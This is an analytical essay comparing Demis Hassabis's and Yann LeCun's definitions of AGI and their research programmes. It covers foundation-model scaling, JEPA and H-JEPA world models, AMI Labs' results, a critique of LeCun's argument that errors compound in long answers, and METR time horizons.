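A forecast with all five parts might give a 50% chance that, by the end of 2030, a single AI system will outscore 90% of qualified accountants, solicitors and radiologists on new tasks set by an independent body, within the same time limit and for no more than a professional's fee. This covers far less than most people mean by AGI, and a forecaster would need several such statements to cover robotics, original research and speed of learning. But Hassabis and LeCun could each estimate the probability of this outcome without first agreeing whether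 such a system, or human professionals, should be called general.

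## How each definition relates to a research programme

Hassabis and LeCun both expect machines to match people eventually, but they are pursuing different approaches. In January 2026, Hassabis said Google DeepMind was enlarging its foundation models while looking for a few missing ideas to add to them. LeCun left Meta to build world models that learn mainly from video and other sensor data. Each man's definition suits his own research programme, and either could have influenced the other.

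### Google DeepMind's route to AGI

Hassabis told Kantrowitz he was sure that large foundation models would be "the key component" of the final AGI systems, and his only doubt was whether they would be the whole system. He thought existing methods could still improve a lot, both in the initial training and in the later stages that teach a model to reason before it answers. But if pushed, he would guess that AGI would need one or two big innovations as well as scaling (training larger models with more data and computing power).

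Hassabis gave Bloomberg slightly different odds at Davos. According to Stellar Moments' summary of the interview, *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026), he saw a 50% chance that transformers alone would lead to AGI, and thought that fewer than five breakthroughs might still be needed. The transformer is the neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that nearly all LLMs use. Hassabis also said that LeCun was "clearly wrong" to think transformers were a dead end. In July, LeCun was still calling LLMs a dead end, according to Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026).

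The difference between one breakthrough and four matters a great deal because Hassabis told Manyika that they would be on the level of transformers or deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error. In 2013, DeepMind showed that deep reinforcement learning could master Atari games, and the transformer followed four years later. At one breakthrough every four years, two more would take about eight years and four would take about sixteen. The rate is probably higher now because far more people work on AI and AI helps them, but nobody knows by how much.

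Hassabis expects to need world models, among other things, and works directly on Genie, Google DeepMind's system for generating environments that a user can move around in. He told Kantrowitz that Google's video generator, Veo, is also a rough model of the physical world, because its liquids and objects have to behave realistically enough to convince a human viewer, though he conceded that its physics is not completely accurate. A robot with a good world model could simulate many courses of action and choose one. Google plans to eventually combine its work on text, images and video in one model.

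Google was already working on world models, so LeCun exaggerates when he says of Silicon Valley, as Kahn quotes him, "They're all digging the same trench." Goldfeder and colleagues list Genie 2 and Dreamer 4, both from Google DeepMind, alongside LeCun's own architecture as promising ways to learn new tasks quickly.

### How JEPA works

LeCun's architecture is called JEPA, for joint-embedding predictive architecture. An embedding, or representation, is a list of numbers that a neural network produces to summarise an input. LeCun set out the approach in a 2022 paper, and AMI Labs is now developing it. For a robot arm pushing a cup, one round of training goes as follows:

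1. An encoder, which is a neural network, turns the current camera image into a representation.
2. A second network, the predictor, takes this representation and the arm's next movement, and predicts the representation of the next image.
3. The encoder turns the actual next image into a representation.
4. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the difference between the prediction and the actual representation.

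The system never has to predict the image itself. If a tree is swaying outside the window, the encoder can ignore the movement of the leaves, which nobody could predict, and keep the position of the cup.

However, the networks can make no errors without learning anything. If the encoder produces the same list of zeros for every image, the predictor can simply predict zeros every time. Researchers call this collapse. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) prevents it by adding a training penalty for representations that, across many images, don't follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) spread evenly in all directions. A constant output is a single point, so it incurs a heavy penalty.

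They also found a subtler kind of collapse. In recordings of robots in many different rooms, the encoder can keep information about the room and discard information about the robot. The room hardly changes during a recording, so it is easy to predict, and the representations are still well spread out because the rooms differ. Without a remedy, the system's plans were no better than leaving the arm still. Zhang and colleagues fixed this by training another network to infer the robot's action from two successive representations, which forced the encoder to keep information about the robot.

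This failure points to a weakness in LeCun's principle that a system should ignore what it cannot predict. Some unpredictable things are irrelevant, like the leaves, but others matter, like a child who may run into the road. Developers may need to build in other ways of telling the two apart, as Zhang and colleagues did.

### Why not predict pixels or words?

LeCun told Manyika that developers had tried to "tokenize the world" by cutting images into small squares and treating each square like a word. He thought the results were poor because the details of a video depend on things the camera hasn't recorded. A model also cannot give every possible image a probability, as it can with words, because even an eight-by-eight-pixel black-and-white image has about 18 billion billion versions.

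Video generators avoid this problem by producing plausible images without listing the alternatives. Veo's realistic liquids and reflections suggest that a model can learn some physics this way, so LeCun's argument does not rule out pixel prediction. His case that it is wasteful is stronger. A robot picking up a cup does not need to predict how light will fall on every leaf in the background, and a model that uses capacity on such details has less available for the task.

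LeCun objects to LLMs in robotics for a similar reason. Text leaves out most of what a camera records, and he thinks a machine should search for plans in a space of continuous representations, not in words.

### Planning by search

A JEPA can plan once it has learned to predict the effects of actions. The user supplies a picture of the goal, such as a cup on a shelf, and the encoder turns it into a representation. The predictor then estimates where different series of movements would lead, and the system searches for the one that ends closest to the goal. It carries out the first part of the plan, observes the result and plans again.

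A robot with five possible moves at each step has about 95 trillion possible 20-step plans, too many to try one by one. But if a higher-level planner first picks five intermediate goals, four steps apart, the robot has only 625 four-step plans to try for each goal, or 3,125 in total, plus the work of choosing the goals.

H-JEPA adds this kind of hierarchy. Each level predicts twice as far ahead per step as the level below and passes its predictions down as goals. In one test, a simulated four-legged robot had to navigate a maze. The upper levels retained the robot's position but lost the details of its legs, which move too fast to predict far ahead. The robot reached its goal 18% of the time with one level and 73% with three, and planning with three levels used less computing power.

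The gain came partly from giving each level its own representation. A rival hierarchy that used the same representation at every level did about half as well in the maze. But more levels did not always help. The three-level version did badly at pushing a T-shaped block, probably because the training recordings were too short.

These results support LeCun's view that a planner should work at several levels of detail. They also fit his emphasis on adaptation, since the system can pursue a new goal without more training. But Zhang and colleagues trained a separate model for each simulated environment and gave it goals in that same environment, so they did not test how quickly a model learns an unfamiliar environment.

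### What AMI Labs has to show for its money

AMI Labs announced in March 2026 that it had raised $1.03 billion (*Official launch*, 2026). Bloomberg put the company's value at $3.5 billion before the new money (*Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding*, 2026).

H-JEPA, published in October, is AMI Labs' clearest result so far. All five researchers list AMI Labs as an affiliation, whereas most earlier papers by members of its team had ties to previous employers, according to The French Tech Journal's *The AMI Labs Observatory*. Zhang and colleagues tested H-JEPA on recordings of real robots and found that the arm movements it planned were closer to a human operator's than those planned by a single-level model. But no robot carried out these plans, and the researchers describe controlling a physical robot as a next step.

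The French Tech Journal also lists work on financial data and self-driving cars. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) developed *RoboJEPA* at Meta, though the journal presents it as part of AMI's programme, so LeCun's former employer is still investing in his architecture. The team trained predictors with up to 8 billion parameters on recordings from 12 kinds of robot. Prediction error fell as computing power increased, along a curve regular enough to forecast how larger models would do. Larger models also did better on a real robot arm. Models with at least 2 billion parameters kept hold of an object after grasping it, while smaller ones often opened the gripper and dropped it.

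This supports JEPA, but it also supports two of Hassabis's beliefs, because scaling helped, and it helped a model with broad training. RoboJEPA fits the usual meaning of a foundation model, since its developers trained it on varied data for use on many robots. Its predictor is a transformer, as are H-JEPA's predictors, so Hassabis's defence of transformers doesn't address LeCun's main objection, which is to training them to predict the next piece of text.

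On 29 October, LeCun and Randall Balestriero of Brown University, also an H-JEPA researcher, published a comparison between a small model and an LLM 660 times its size. They concluded that the small model, with suitable training data, represents the world better (Cadot, 2026, *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM ne*). A better representation could make learning easier, but it doesn't mean the small model can do the larger one's work. The following month, NYU CDS's *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026) described a world model that LeCun helped to develop at New York University. The model can adjust while planning, for instance when an object is lighter than expected. That is a step towards the continual learning that Hassabis also wants.

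AMI Labs has not announced a product. In September its vice president for world models, Michael Rabbat, said the company was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026). The lack of a product is unsurprising six months after the funding round, but it means the evidence for LeCun's approach comes from research demonstrations, while LLMs have hundreds of millions of users.

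### Whether small errors ruin long answers

LeCun has a mathematical argument that LLMs are the wrong foundation. He presented it in a lecture at Harvard in 2024, and Goldfeder and colleagues repeat its conclusion. An LLM writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. Suppose each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course. The probability that an answer of *n* tokens is still correct is then:

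(1 − e)^n

If *e* is 0.001, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 37% chance of being correct. At 10,000 tokens, the chance is less than one in 20,000.

The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that errors are independent, that each token is equally risky, and that the system never corrects a mistake. The last assumption matters most. A programmer writing a long program makes many mistakes and fixes most of them after running it, and LLM-based agents now do the same.

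Suppose instead that a system with an uncorrected error has a 5% chance at each step of noticing and fixing it. The table compares this with LeCun's formula, keeping *e* at 0.001. In the last column, one error in ten is permanent, such as deleting the only copy of a file.

| Steps | No repairs | All errors repairable | One error in ten permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 98% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 98% | 89% |
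| 10,000 | Less than 0.01% | 98% | 36% |

The length of the task hardly matters if the system can repair every error. If some errors are permanent, the chance of success again falls exponentially with length, as in LeCun's argument, but it takes about ten times as many steps to fall as far.

Evidence from long tasks suggests that repair is important. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

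A system that failed half of all one-hour tasks, and kept failing at the same rate, would complete a 27-hour task about once in 134 million attempts. LeCun could reply that *e* has fallen, which is possible, since a failure rate of 2.5% an hour would produce a 27-hour horizon. But if an agent wrote 500,000 tokens during such a task and repaired nothing, it could make only about one mistake per 720,000 tokens and still succeed half the time. Models visibly make mistakes far more often than that and then correct them, so repair explains the longer horizon better than a lower *e* does.

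LeCun could also say, correctly, that an agent is no longer a pure LLM if it runs its own code and checks the results. But then the formula is an argument against pure LLMs, which the leading laboratories no longer rely on for long tasks.

The formula is still a useful warning about reliability. If failures did occur at a constant rate, a model with a 27-hour horizon at 50% success would have a horizon of about nine hours at 80% and only 23 minutes at 99%. Hassabis similarly told Bloomberg that someone who wants to hand over a whole task and forget about it can't use a system that is good at 95% of it. METR's tasks are also mostly software work, where a program can be run again after a mistake, whereas a robot can't undo dropping a wine glass. The 27-hour figure comes from tasks with checkable answers, which makes mistakes easier to find.

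Errors accumulate in world models too. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that errors compound when a single-level JEPA predicts many small steps, so their system predicts fewer, longer ones. If each prediction independently had a 1% chance of being badly wrong, a run of 40 would avoid bad errors 67% of the time, and a run of 10 would avoid them 90% of the time. Zholus and colleagues train their model on its own predictions so that it learns to cope with its errors. Both teams' systems can also observe the real result and plan again, much as a coding agent does when it runs a test. Because checking and correcting helps with either architecture, the accumulation of errors is a poor reason to choose JEPA over an LLM.

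### Which came first

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that their research preferences follow from their definition. If the goal is to learn new tasks quickly, they say, a system needs general background knowledge. It can get this from self-supervised learning, in which a model learns from unlabelled data by predicting some parts from others. World models then let it plan for situations it has not met before.

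The argument is reasonable, but LLMs also get most of their knowledge from self-supervised learning, which Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge "fueled the rise of GPTs". A definition based on learning speed therefore favours self-supervised learning but not JEPA in particular, and it favours world models only if they learn faster.

Hassabis's definition seems to favour a single broad system, since one person can talk, plan and catch a ball. But a group of specialised models could meet the same standard if another program chose between them. Goldfeder and colleagues suggest a similar approach that combines specialised modules.

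The dates also suggest that neither man derived his research from his definition. LeCun published his plan for JEPA almost four years before the paper on Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, and he told Manyika he had worked on predicting video for at least ten years before prediction succeeded so well with text. Hassabis says he has always defined AGI by the abilities of the human mind, and DeepMind was pursuing general learning long before LLMs became popular. Each man's definition seems more likely to have grown out of the same convictions as his research. LeCun has long believed intelligence begins with understanding the physical world, so a definition that doesn't favour exams or conversation would appeal to him.

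Commercial interests may have strengthened these preferences. On 19 December 2025, four days after LeCun's podcast and three days before Hassabis's reply, Smith (2025) reported that LeCun was in talks to raise money for his company at a valuation of about $3.5 billion. The company would be much harder to fund if investors thought LLMs would soon do everything. Google sells access to Gemini and wants one assistant that works on phones, computers and glasses, so it benefits if people see breadth as the mark of intelligence. Hassabis's high bar also gives him a reason to dismiss rivals' announcements. He told Kantrowitz that AGI should not become "a marketing term for commercial gain".

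Commercial interest does not explain the definitions very well. Hassabis sets the bar for AGI so high that Google cannot claim to have reached it either. LeCun's emphasis on learning speed looked convenient in February, when LLMs were poor at unfamiliar games. But by September an LLM-based system was learning such games in fewer moves than people, so the measure no longer made LLMs look bad.

AMI's marketing does not follow LeCun's definition. In its funding announcement, AMI promises "universally intelligent systems", although LeCun told Manyika that there can never be a completely general intelligence. Investors presumably invested because of his record and the prospect of useful robots, not because of his definition.

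### AlphaFold and the choice between one system and many

AlphaFold complicates a simple contrast between Hassabis the generalist and LeCun the specialist, because Hassabis's laboratory built it for one purpose. More than 3 million researchers had used it by early 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

A typical protein could fold into roughly 10³⁰⁰ shapes, far too many to check. AlphaFold learned from about 150,000 structures that biologists had worked out over several decades, which let it go almost directly to a plausible shape. Hassabis told Manyika that he looks for three things in such a problem: an enormous number of possible solutions, enough data or a simulator to learn from, and a clear measure of success. These are good criteria for choosing where to build a specialized system, and they don't depend on any definition of AGI.

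Hassabis also told Kantrowitz that hybrid systems, which combine neural networks with other methods, might be part of the route to AGI. His examples were AlphaFold and AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. LeCun praised the same line of work to Manyika because AlphaGo searches for good moves instead of just producing the most likely one.

AlphaFold is also an awkward example for LeCun's side. It is an excellent specialist, but it cannot learn to fold laundry or play chess, so it would score very badly on a measure of how quickly a system learns new tasks. AMI Labs seems to accept in practice that an adaptable system needs a broader base, since researchers associated with it are applying one framework to robots, driving and finance.

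### What would count against each programme

LeCun's AMI Labs and Hassabis both want systems that understand the real world, have persistent memory, and can reason and plan. Both men think a few conceptual breakthroughs are still needed. They disagree over whether a model trained largely on text should be at the centre, and whether a world model should generate images or predict only representations.

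In January 2026 Hassabis told Bloomberg that a breakthrough in physical intelligence was 18 months to two years away, which means between July 2027 and January 2028. A short delay would be only weak evidence against his research programme. The evidence would be stronger if developers gave Gemini-like models good memory and continual learning, trained them on plenty of robot data, and found that they still failed at chores in unfamiliar kitchens. It would be stronger still if a system without an LLM learned those chores quickly and then mastered language and mathematics.

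The most damaging result for LeCun would be an LLM-based robot that could reliably do the housework in an unfamiliar house without a separate world model. A narrower failure would be if a system like Genie, which generates images, guided robots as well as a JEPA with the same data and computing power. LeCun would then have been right that machines need world models but wrong about how to build them. JEPA could also keep improving in simulated mazes but never do as well on physical robots.

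It may be harder to judge who was right if the first system with every human ability combines an LLM with a JEPA. LeCun could say that the LLM was not enough, and Hassabis that it was the key component. Researchers could test these claims by replacing each part in turn with the best available alternative, retraining the system with the same budget and measuring which abilities it lost.
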